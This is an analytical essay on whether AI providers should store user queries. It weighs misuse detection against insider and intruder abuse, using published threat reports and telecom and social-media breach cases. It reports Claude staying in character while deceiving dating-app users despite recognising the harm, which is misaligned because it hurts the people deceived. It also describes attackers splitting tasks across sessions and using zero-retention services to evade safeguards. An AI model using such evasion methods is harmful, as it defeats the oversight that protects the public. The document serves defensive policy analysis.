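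Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to a White House deadline of December 31, 2026, for hiring outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The standards could cover access to customer data, but the underlying accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking a law.

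An auditor could learn a good deal without reading many queries. If a provider's employees opened 5,000 customer records in a month, the auditor could pick 200 of those occasions at random and ask for the reason behind each. If 50 of the 5,000 had no good reason, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only five were improper, perhaps because one employee looked up a former partner or a competitor, the chance would be about 18%. The auditor should therefore also target likely abuses, such as repeated access to one customer or access to records that hadn't been flagged beforehand. The auditor would also have to check that engineers can't reach the data without leaving an entry in the log.

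Facebook's experience shows how an outside audit can fail. After a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to examine its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged the controls effective from February 2015 to February 2017, even though Facebook learned during that time that an app developer had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook chose and paid PwC, and PwC relied partly on what Facebook's managers told it. Audits would be stronger if a regulator or the customers chose the auditor, and if the auditor could search the systems without asking managers what to look at.

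### Laws that lag and laws that require more monitoring

Even a well-written law can fail to cover later technology. The 1968 wiretap law protected only voice, so it did not cover data sent between computers, as witnesses discussed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight on Communications Privacy* (1984). By then, email companies were keeping copies of private messages, often for about three months. The U.S. Senate (1986) warned in a report that these copies might have no constitutional protection because a third party controlled them.

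Congress extended the 1968 Wiretap Act to electronic messages in 1986 but left its ban on random monitoring limited to voice services. Legislators writing an AI law today could leave a similar gap. A rule about "prompts" might not clearly cover an agent that works for a week on a company's files, or the summaries and scores that a provider keeps after deleting the text.

A broader rule can adapt better. The GDPR's requirement to keep personal data no longer than necessary applies to AI queries, although it was not written with chatbots in mind. But until a regulator or court decides, a provider may not know whether 30 days is too long.

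The other danger is that legislators will require more storage. The EU did this with its 2006 directive, and an FCC rule makes American telephone companies keep long-distance billing records for 18 months. Governments may want similar powers over AI providers after a serious crime. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June without telling the police. Canadian ministers pressed the company to report more such cases. A legal duty to report threats would give providers a reason to keep more text and have more employees read it, since they would need to decide which users were dangerous and which were writing fiction.

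## Does keeping queries catch misuse that instant screening misses?

Requiring AI providers to store more text makes the public safer only if that text reveals misuse that instant classifiers miss. Providers have published dozens of cases of misuse, but they rarely separate what a classifier caught in one request from what an investigator later found in the records. The cases show fairly clearly that stored queries help investigators learn who is behind a suspicious request and what else that person did, but they are weaker evidence that stored queries expose attackers who would otherwise have gone undetected.

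### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through its automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. It banned more accounts than this, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

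They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage they did or could have done. The researchers added these parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one part was zero, even for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how much attention an account deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

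The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to attackers using AI for more of the work inside networks they have already entered, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. The selection of accounts could also have affected the share. If investigators wrote fuller records in the second half, or spent more time on serious cases, the share would have risen without any change in attackers' behavior.

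More important for the argument about retention, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that dangerous accounts were hard to recognise by their techniques. The median account used 16. The operator of a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Skill was no better a guide, since the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The espionage campaign stood out because its operator had linked the steps so that the model could carry out much of the attack by itself.

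Software that reads a longer stretch of activity is more likely than a classifier that scores single requests to detect how the steps of a misuse attempt fit together. However, the steps may all occur within one session, and then the provider needs the text only until the session ends. Guru and colleagues don't break down the 832 accounts by how Anthropic found them, so their study can't show how many instant screening would have missed.

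### What revealed the cases in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual cases in more detail. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine are influence operations, attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine. It credits two more to its "internal detections" and the other five to its investigations, a term too broad to show how those cases were first found. In one of those five, an early clue was on the public web, where a network of fake news sites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

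In one of the biology cases, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for Claude to write a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Scientists also do such research to develop vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service covert access to AI models. The platform used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide what the scientists were asking.

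This case supports both sides of the retention debate. The instant classifier needed no stored history to raise the alarm and block every exchange linked to the application. But zero data retention (ZDR) hid much of what the platform's other users were doing. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through companies with ZDR. Anthropic could still describe how the developers had built the platform, probably because they built it using accounts outside the ZDR service.

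Even after the investigation, Anthropic couldn't tell what the virus research was for. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to make a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

A dating fraud is Anthropic's clearest example of harm that may not show in a single exchange. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio had assured these users that everyone on the service was human. Its instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic writes that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". To detect it, an investigator would have had to compare many exchanges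 or look at the business behind them.

It's less clear that stored conversations exposed the studio. Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the studio. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic often catches such accounts through general signs of account abuse, which may not require reading any conversations. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A classifier that checked the reasoning might have caught those exchanges immediately.

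The third case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic was using Claude to produce daily material for a radio station, and most of it read like the work of a local journalist. After the tip, Anthropic's review found forged government documents, files on opposition politicians, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic didn't discover the operation through its records, but they helped it confirm the tip and see how much more the user was doing. At some point Claude had also refused to help name real people as militants. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this was before the tip, but if it was, the refusal may have been a warning that nobody followed up.

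### Splitting a task across sessions

Anthropic has some direct evidence that splitting up a task helps people get past its safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. A group in Yemen split up its work on missile guidance software in the same way, and the safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all.

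In both cases, Claude or the safeguards refused some of the users' requests. A provider could treat the first refusal as grounds for suspicion and keep that account's traffic from then on, much as American telephone companies were allowed to monitor a subscriber they had reason to suspect. Storing everyone's traffic also lets the provider see what the account did before the first refusal, and gives it a chance of finding people who never trigger a refusal.

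A Russian procurement manager came close to that second type. The manager used Claude to buy restricted goods through intermediaries in other countries, for customers that included the Russian government and defence companies. Anthropic found such work particularly hard to identify because each request, such as a price enquiry or a supplier search, looked mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, and a classifier trained to look for sanctions evasion might have flagged one of those on its own.

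The best published evidence for searching stored traffic is a brief remark in Anthropic's discussion of biology. Anthropic said it had recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped a weapons programme. Anthropic couldn't have made this search if it had deleted the text. The evidence would be more persuasive if Anthropic had published how many of the worrying efforts its classifiers had already flagged. A drawback of the method is that most of the scientists whose work the search turned up were doing nothing alarming.

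Anthropic's biology classifier let through almost everything from two researchers working on toxins, as Anthropic intended. It designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, whereas these researchers were designing new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't be the only safeguard in such fields and that it needs to know who the user is and keep some record of what they do. But it banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, which a provider can often detect from network addresses and payment details, without the text of any query.

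Keeping records also doesn't guarantee that a provider will stop an attack quickly. One criminal group used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's requests with the legitimate owners'. Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed either attack, so it's impossible to tell whether stored history shortened them.

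### The latest reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians controlled a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Russians mainly used OpenAI's models to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them using the models to write campaign material.

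A classifier trained to recognise propaganda could easily misclassify such a report as office work. The report is far more useful to an investigator than a social media post because the operators describe their own plans in it. This supports keeping text that a person or a capable model can read later, although a better instant classifier might also learn to recognise these reports.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and ended up exposing a fake think tank with copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. Both investigations concerned ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, so these cases can't show how well it would have done with a business customer that had zero data retention (ZDR).

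The November 16 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. The May edition drew on what Google saw in Gemini and on its work helping organisations that had suffered break-ins. In May Google also announced the first attacker it had found with what it believes is an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Such reports help companies defend their networks, but they are poor evidence about retention because they combine what Google learned from Gemini queries with what it learned elsewhere.

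A provider's records also cover only part of many operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The dating studio used Claude for its invented people, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about a Kenyan political operation shows that companies can sometimes fill this gap by sharing what they find, which doesn't require either of them to keep every customer's queries.

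### Who is missing from the published cases

These samples contain only people whom a provider caught. Cross-session detection is meant to find careful attackers, and the most successful of them won't appear in any threat report. Accounts with ZDR are probably also underrepresented among the 832, because the researchers needed a detailed description of what each account had done.

The companies are also reporting on themselves. Anthropic uses its September report to argue for data retention. Google announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that also promotes its security product. The cases may still be true, and outsiders have corroborated some of them. But each company decides which cases to publish and how much to reveal about how it found them.

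No provider publishes how much misuse occurs under ZDR. Anthropic's biology case shows that some does, but one case doesn't establish the rate. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even for ZDR customers, so it could publish a rough measure without storing any more text, by comparing flags per million requests with and without ZDR. This would show whether people planning obvious misuse prefer ZDR, but it would miss the subtle attacks that are central to the argument.

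Only one case of misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, the models to which Anthropic's June retention rule applies. It was a case of distillation, apparently by Zhipu, a Chinese developer that gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities after Anthropic's safeguards degraded its attempts. It is therefore mainly evidence that Fable's safeguards work. The report may contain no other cases because these safeguards deterred attackers, because the models had been available too briefly, or because Anthropic missed some. No one has yet published a case in which the June rule caught an attack that instant screening had let through.

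### A worked example of false alarms

A hypothetical with invented numbers shows what each layer of checking needs from stored records. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions in a month, of which 100 are malicious. An instant classifier catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A slower second review of all the flagged sessions keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

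| Stage | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 112 |
| Left after the second review | 81 | About 100 | About 45% |

If a person needed ten minutes to read each session, reading every session the classifier flagged would take nearly 1,700 hours. Reading only the 181 sessions left after an automated second review would take about 30 hours. Human reviewers would read about 100 innocent sessions instead of 10,000, but nine more malicious sessions would be missed.

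A provider that deletes everything immediately can't carry out the second review later. But that review requires only the 10,090 flagged sessions, or about 0.1% of the traffic. False alarms therefore justify keeping what a classifier flags, as Amazon does for most OpenAI models, but not the other 99.9%. The argument for keeping everything depends on the ten malicious sessions that the classifier never flagged.

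Whether history would help find those ten missed sessions depends on how they are spread across accounts. Suppose the 100 malicious sessions came from ten accounts with ten sessions each, and the classifier's misses were random. The chance of it missing all ten sessions from a given account would be one in ten billion. The provider would almost certainly have flagged every attacker already, and a full month of text would only add detail about what they did.

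Now suppose the attackers had split their work so well that the classifier had only a 5% chance of catching each session. It would miss all ten of an account's sessions about 60% of the time, so on average six of the ten attackers would escape notice. Cross-session detection is meant to catch those six. Some of them might still show up in the classifier's scores, for instance as a run of results just below the alarm threshold. The provider could keep those scores and delete the text.

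The example assumes that the two reviews make unrelated mistakes. But both reviews might wrongly flag a security company's legitimate work every time, or miss the same well-disguised attack. The 100 false alarms would then include the same few customers month after month, and the provider would read much more of their staff's work than the average suggests.

### Eleven months in which nobody looked

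Stored queries help catch misuse only if someone searches them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers hadn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. It had the transcripts but didn't check them during that time. According to The Next Web, the risk report it published in February 2026 didn't consider the platforms the contractors used. There was good reason to check the transcripts, because many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors didn't have adequate screening.

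Anthropic eventually had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. The most serious were a handful of conversations whose content could have been used for either peaceful or harmful purposes.

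This is encouraging for the workload of human reviewers. If Sonnet 5 had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 133 million exchanges, as the classifier does in the hypothetical, staff would have had 133,000 to read. A capable model with more time to analyze stored text may raise far fewer false alarms than a classifier that has to finish before the reply is sent.

But a model can also raise few alarms because it misses a lot. The people who ran the deliberate exercises know which conversations they meant to be harmful, so the share of those conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged would be better evidence of how well the search worked than the small number of alarms.

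The review also covered a much longer period than Anthropic's 30-day deletion rule would allow for ordinary customer queries. Under that rule, Anthropic could have rechecked only about the last month of the eleven-month gap. A provider that keeps queries for a short time has to discover its failures quickly. It could send a known harmful test request through every channel each day and check that an alarm arrives.

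After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and acknowledged an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The flaw that a few contractors had used to obtain an API key also went unnoticed for several weeks, and it exposed Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks.

### Comparing detection with and without stored history

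A provider could answer much of this question by testing misuse detection on the same traffic with and without stored history. It could use a month of traffic from customers who already allow storage and have outside testers add 100 staged attacks. Some attacks would be obvious from one request, while others would unfold over several days or be split among several accounts.

One detection system would scan each exchange once and keep only scores and metadata. A second would also keep the text of flagged exchanges, and a third would keep all text for 30 days. The people judging the alarms wouldn't know which accounts were staged. For each system, the provider would publish how many attacks it found, how soon, and how many innocent customers' sessions a person had to read.

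If the second system found 60 of the attacks and the third found 85, keeping everything would have a large benefit, which customers and legislators could weigh against the risks. If the third found 63, keeping only flagged exchanges would work almost as well. Repeating the test with seven days of text would show whether the provider needs the full 30. The provider could also run the third system with no human access to the text, to see how much detection would be lost under the designs that OpenAI and Anthropic are now introducing.

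Staged attacks can only include tricks that the testers think of, so a similar comparison on real attacks would help. Anthropic could start with the 832 accounts it has already studied. It could run its current instant classifiers on each exchange separately and count the accounts that they never flag. For each of those accounts, it could publish whether the first clue came from stored text, metadata or an outside tip.

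## How often do insiders and intruders abuse stored communications?

Employees and intruders have misused customers' records at telephone companies, search engines and social networks, so stored AI queries are also at risk. No one knows how often such misuse happens. Several of the best-known cases were discovered only through a victim's complaint, a tip or a software fault, and companies publish very little about how often their staff open customers' data.

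### A Google engineer who read teenagers' accounts

In July 2010 Google dismissed a 27-year-old engineer who had allegedly spied on at least four teenagers. As a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep Google's services running, he could open users' emails, chats and phone records. When a 15-year-old boy wouldn't tell him the name of his new girlfriend, the engineer found her name and number in the boy's call logs and threatened to call her. The website Gawker reported these details, according to AFP's *Google fires engineer for violating privacy policies* (2010). Google confirmed only that he had broken its privacy rules.

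Google fired an engineer who had snooped on users' accounts after parents and children complained about him, according to The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails*. He had boasted about his access and taunted a boy with what he found. If he had read the same accounts and kept quiet, his victims would not have known to complain.

Google promised to spend much more time auditing its logs. It also confirmed that it had dismissed another employee for a similar breach, but it wouldn't reveal how many of its 20,000 employees could open users' accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users* cites a Google employee who said the company hadn't pressed charges because one of the families wanted to stay anonymous. The case therefore left no court record, and the public learned of it from a gossip site two months after the dismissal.

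Google dismissed 18 people over security incidents in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 36 in 2020, according to an internal document described in Vice's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*. Most of these cases probably did not involve users. In 2020, 86% of the allegations included mishandling confidential information, for example by passing internal material to outsiders. Another 10% concerned misuse of systems, which covers improper access to both user data and other employees' data.

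The 10% is a share of allegations, and Google deals with some offenders through warnings or training. Taking 10% of the 36 dismissals, or about four people, is therefore not a valid way to estimate how many people Google dismissed for snooping on users.

In its reply to Vice, Google described tighter controls than the 2010 engineer seems to have faced. It said employees had to justify access to user data, sensitive data required several stages of review, and the company monitored access for anomalies. It also said it tells employees how many investigations it carries out and how they end.

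### Customer records for sale at AT&T's call centres

Three call-centre workers at an AT&T contractor in Mexico, whose jobs required them to open customer accounts, opened 68,701 without permission between November 2013 and April 2014, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of AT&T Services, Inc* (2015). They wanted names and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, which anyone could use to request a code that unlocks an AT&T phone for use on other networks. At least two confessed to selling the details to a buyer they knew as "El Pelon". Someone then used the details of 51,422 customers to make 290,803 unlock requests.

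The workers averaged more than 130 improper lookups each per day for 168 days, including weekends. AT&T also had earlier warnings. In December 2012, an AT&T employee became suspicious of a worker at the same call centre, which dismissed the worker for opening accounts without leaving the usual notes. A second worker came under suspicion a month later. AT&T didn't report either incident to the authorities until September 2014, when it re-examined them in light of the larger breach.

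AT&T began investigating the larger breach on April 3, 2014, and finished notifying customers on July 3, eight months after the improper access began. It later found that workers in Colombia and the Philippines had accessed about 211,000 more accounts to get unlock codes. The law firm Proskauer (2015) puts the number of these workers at 40.

The FCC settlement required AT&T to pay $25 million, appoint a compliance manager and file progress reports for three years. AT&T had already stopped using the Mexican call centre and hidden full Social Security numbers from call-centre managers. Its most effective change may have been to stop requiring customers to supply personal information to get an unlock code, starting in December 2014. After that, the stolen details could no longer be used to get codes.

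### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Two Twitter employees could look up the people behind anonymous accounts, although neither needed to for their work. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed relationships with media figures in the Middle East. In late 2014 a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a luxury watch. Shortly afterwards, Abouammo began using an internal tool called Profile Viewer to look up @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption, according to the US Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix* (2026).

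The second employee, Ali Alzabarah, was a site reliability engineer, like the man Google dismissed. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* accuses him of viewing the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015, mostly in June. On June 6 he allegedly looked up four accounts within half an hour. About five hours later, a Saudi official saved a note about the same four people, including where some of them were and what devices they used.

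Saudi police could already ask Twitter for data in emergencies, and had done so for at least 33 of the accounts that Alzabarah allegedly viewed. At least one of the accounts he viewed had posted pictures of a bomb, so some of the Saudi interest may have been legitimate. But he could see much more than Twitter gave the police, including a log of everything a user had done on the site. Twitter had no record of an emergency request for two of the four people in the official's note.

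Alzabarah's alleged lookups continued for six months. In 2018 The New York Times reported that Western intelligence officials had alerted Twitter. The day after Twitter's managers confronted him, Alzabarah left the country and resigned by email on the way, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. Since December 2015, Twitter has restricted user information to employees whose duties require access.

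A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other charges. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, but it left his other convictions in place, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. Alzabarah has not stood trial.

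The harm to users may have been severe. Claims Journal's *Spies in Silicon Valley* (2020) reports that human rights groups had identified six Saudis under arrest who had run anonymous or pseudonymous accounts critical of the government. It's hard to prove that the Twitter data led to any particular arrest, since a government has other ways to identify its critics. But an email address, a phone number and an IP address could have been enough to identify them. An AI provider that deletes query text but keeps account details would still hold this kind of information.

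### Intruders in wiretapping systems

Before the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders installed software on the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile network. Over the following months they tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

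The switches, made by Ericsson, already contained software for court-ordered wiretaps. One part copied a call and sent the copy to the police. A separate management program recorded which taps an operator had requested, so an auditor could compare them with the active ones. Vodafone had received the copying software in a 2003 upgrade but hadn't bought the management program, so its switches could tap customers' calls without this check.

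The intruders' software activated the copying function directly and sent the calls to 14 prepaid "shadow" phones. It kept its list of targets in a hidden part of the switch's memory and altered the commands engineers would have used to list running programs. Encrypting the radio link between phone and mast didn't protect the calls, because they were unencrypted inside Vodafone's network. AI queries are similarly unencrypted once they reach the provider.

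Ericsson found the rogue software while investigating why one switch had begun reporting undelivered text messages in January 2005. Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed at once, which probably alerted the intruders. That July, Vodafone wiped access logs during a server upgrade and destroyed one site's visitor books under its normal retention policy. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million in 2006, but nobody had established who was responsible when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their account a year later.

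Hackers linked to the Chinese government later reached similar systems in the United States. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that a group called Salt Typhoon had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other companies, and might have had access for months to the systems those companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied some information subject to court-ordered requests, and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

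The United States requires telephone companies to build these wiretapping systems. A foreign intelligence service that got into one might learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. An AI provider's list of flagged accounts would be similarly valuable to attackers, because it would show which of them the provider suspected and which methods it had not noticed.

In December 2024 a White House official said the hackers had obtained one administrator's account with access to more than 100,000 routers. That month CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the telephone companies can't read. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions, but it withdrew the ruling that November after its leadership changed.

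### AOL's anonymous searchers

In August 2006, AOL's own research division published about 20 million searches for use in academic research. Some 650,000 people had made them over three months. AOL had replaced each username with a number, but it used the same number for all of one person's searches, so anyone could read them as a single history.

Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of The New York Times identified user 4417749 within days. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, houses sold in a nearby subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters used these clues to find a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also searched for information about medical complaints and her dog.

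AOL apologised and took the file down, but others had already copied it. Its chief technology officer resigned, and the company dismissed two employees.

A month of someone's AI queries would usually be easier to trace to them than a list of their searches. People paste in their CVs, letters and email threads, often with their name at the bottom. Business queries also contain names of projects and clients that would identify the company to anyone in the same industry. Replacing an account name with a number therefore offers little protection if the text leaks.

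### The record at AI companies

Most known incidents at AI companies were accidents or reading that the company had authorised. The largest known example of authorised reading is Project Lily, in which OpenAI uses contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for 404 Media, that the contractors can see whole conversations and one of their aims is to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their prompts.

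OpenAI uses software called Privacy Filter to remove personal details from text before contractors see it. According to Constantin, OpenAI warns on its own page about the software that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models, for users who have turned on the setting that allows it.

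OpenAI's Project Lily shows how many people can read conversations with the company's approval. A provider that lets 20 employees read flagged queries may have hundreds of contractors reading other conversations under a different policy. Project Lily covers consumer chats and exists to improve the model, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI's safety reviewers treat business customers.

Meta has a similar programme. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that contractors saw phone numbers and email addresses in conversations with Meta's chatbot, by their own account, and two said they had seen selfies. Meta said it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may see some of it under its published terms (Fortune, 2025).

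Software faults have exposed some conversations. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after a bug showed users the titles of other people's chats. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone online could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz got in touch, but someone else may have found it first.

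Other incidents at OpenAI did not expose its store of queries. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that in July 2024 an engineer discovered that ChatGPT's Mac app saved conversations unencrypted on users' computers. That week The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. OpenAI's executives had kept this from the public, partly because the hacker hadn't stolen customer data. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, had taken the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API users, but no prompts.

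This record is mild compared with the telephone companies', but it covers only a few years and may be incomplete. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI took more than a year to become public, and an employee who looked up a former partner's chats might never be noticed.

### Which controls would have worked

The table compares six controls with the earlier cases. The judgments are approximate because companies rarely publish full details of how their systems worked at the time.

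| Control | Would probably have stopped or shortened | Would have done little about |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: staff can reach only what their job requires | Twitter; AT&T, if workers couldn't see the digits | Athens |
| Approval by a second person for each access | Google; Twitter; AOL, if someone outside the research team had to approve the release | AT&T, because workers open accounts all day; Athens |
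| Logs that staff can't alter and that someone reads | Google; Twitter; AT&T | Athens, because the software avoided the logs; AOL |
| Notice to the customer after each access | Google; Twitter; AT&T | Athens; Salt Typhoon; AOL |
| Customer-managed keys | Theft of stored text, as from DeepSeek's open database | Twitter and AT&T, which needed the data themselves; Athens |
| Short retention | AOL and Salt Typhoon, partly | Twitter; AT&T; Athens |

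Least privilege would have been the simplest remedy at Twitter, where neither man needed the data. At AT&T it would have required a different screen. Call-centre workers have to verify callers' identities, but they don't need to see the correct four digits to do so. They could type in the digits the caller gives, and the screen could show only whether they match.

An AI provider could apply the same principle by showing a reviewer only the flagged exchange, with the customer's name hidden, and requiring a separate request for the name or the rest of the conversation. This would make it harder for the reviewer to look up a particular person or company, although the text itself might still reveal who wrote it.

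Logs are useful only if the company checks them in time. Twitter's records were detailed enough for the FBI to list individual lookups to the minute, and AT&T could count every account its workers had opened. Both companies had the evidence for months before they acted. Customers who rely on Anthropic's tamper-proof access log therefore need to know how soon someone checks it.

Software could do much of this checking. At AT&T, it could have compared the accounts each worker opened with the calls that worker received, and raised an alert for any account without a matching call. An AI provider could similarly match each record an employee opens to a classifier flag or a support request. Any record without a match would need an explanation.

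Notices of access, like the audit logs that Anthropic offers eligible organisations, inform customers, who have a reason to care about misuse. A Saudi dissident would have taken it very seriously if Twitter had told them that an employee had viewed their account. But a provider can't tell a suspected attacker that it is reading their queries while it investigates. It could delay the notice, perhaps for 90 days, and require a senior employee outside the investigation to approve any longer delay. The notice also has to go out automatically, or an employee who misused their access could suppress it.

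None of these controls would have helped much in Athens, because the intruders had changed the software that the controls depended on. A company can reduce that risk by removing powerful functions it doesn't use, such as Vodafone's wiretapping code. It can also check the running software from a separate system, so an intruder would have to compromise both. If the calls had been encrypted from one phone to the other, the intruders would have heard only scrambled sound. An AI model has to process readable text, so the nearest equivalent for queries is confidential computing.

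Short retention would have prevented less of this abuse than the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day retention period suggests. Twitter needs a user's email address for as long as the account exists, and the Athens intruders listened to live calls. Retention periods matter more for AI queries kept only to detect misuse, because the provider could delete them without breaking the service.

Even then, the benefit of shorter retention depends on how long an intruder stays. A thief who copies a 30-day store once gets 30 days of queries. One who can read the store for 168 days, the length of the improper access at AT&T's Mexican call centre, gets nearly 200 days' worth. Cutting retention to seven days would reduce the first thief's total by more than three quarters, but the second's by only about 12%.

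A provider needs to keep its access logs longer than customers' queries. Vodafone's investigation was harder because the company had destroyed the records of who had entered its buildings and systems. A provider could delete customers' text after 30 days and keep the log of who opened it for several years, as long as the log didn't reproduce the text.

### Why the known cases don't give a rate

The known cases don't show how often staff abuse their access, because they don't include the total number of improper lookups or the number of opportunities for them. They leave out everyone who was never caught and many of those whom a company dismissed quietly.

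CPO Magazine's *Leaked Documents Indicate Google Fired Dozens for Data Misuse* reports that Google dismissed only 0.04% of its roughly 100,000 employees each year. That matches the 36 dismissals in 2020, but the three-year average was about 0.03%. More importantly, the rate can mislead because most of those dismissals concerned company secrets, and many of the employees presumably had no access to users' data. If five of 1,000 employees with access had snooped on users, the rate among them would have been 0.5%.

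An AI provider could publish much better figures without revealing anything about its customers:

- the number of employees and contractors who can read stored queries, separately for safety, support and model improvement
- how many records they opened, and how many of those had no flag or customer request behind them
- how many accesses an auditor checked at random, and how many of those were improper
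- how many violations the provider confirmed, how long each lasted, and whether an audit, a colleague, a customer or an outsider discovered it

The random checks are the most useful of these because they don't depend on someone noticing a problem. But a clean result can't rule out improper access. If an auditor checked 1,000 random accesses and found nothing wrong, the true share of improper accesses could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. For a provider whose staff opened 100,000 records a year, that would be up to 300 improper accesses a year.

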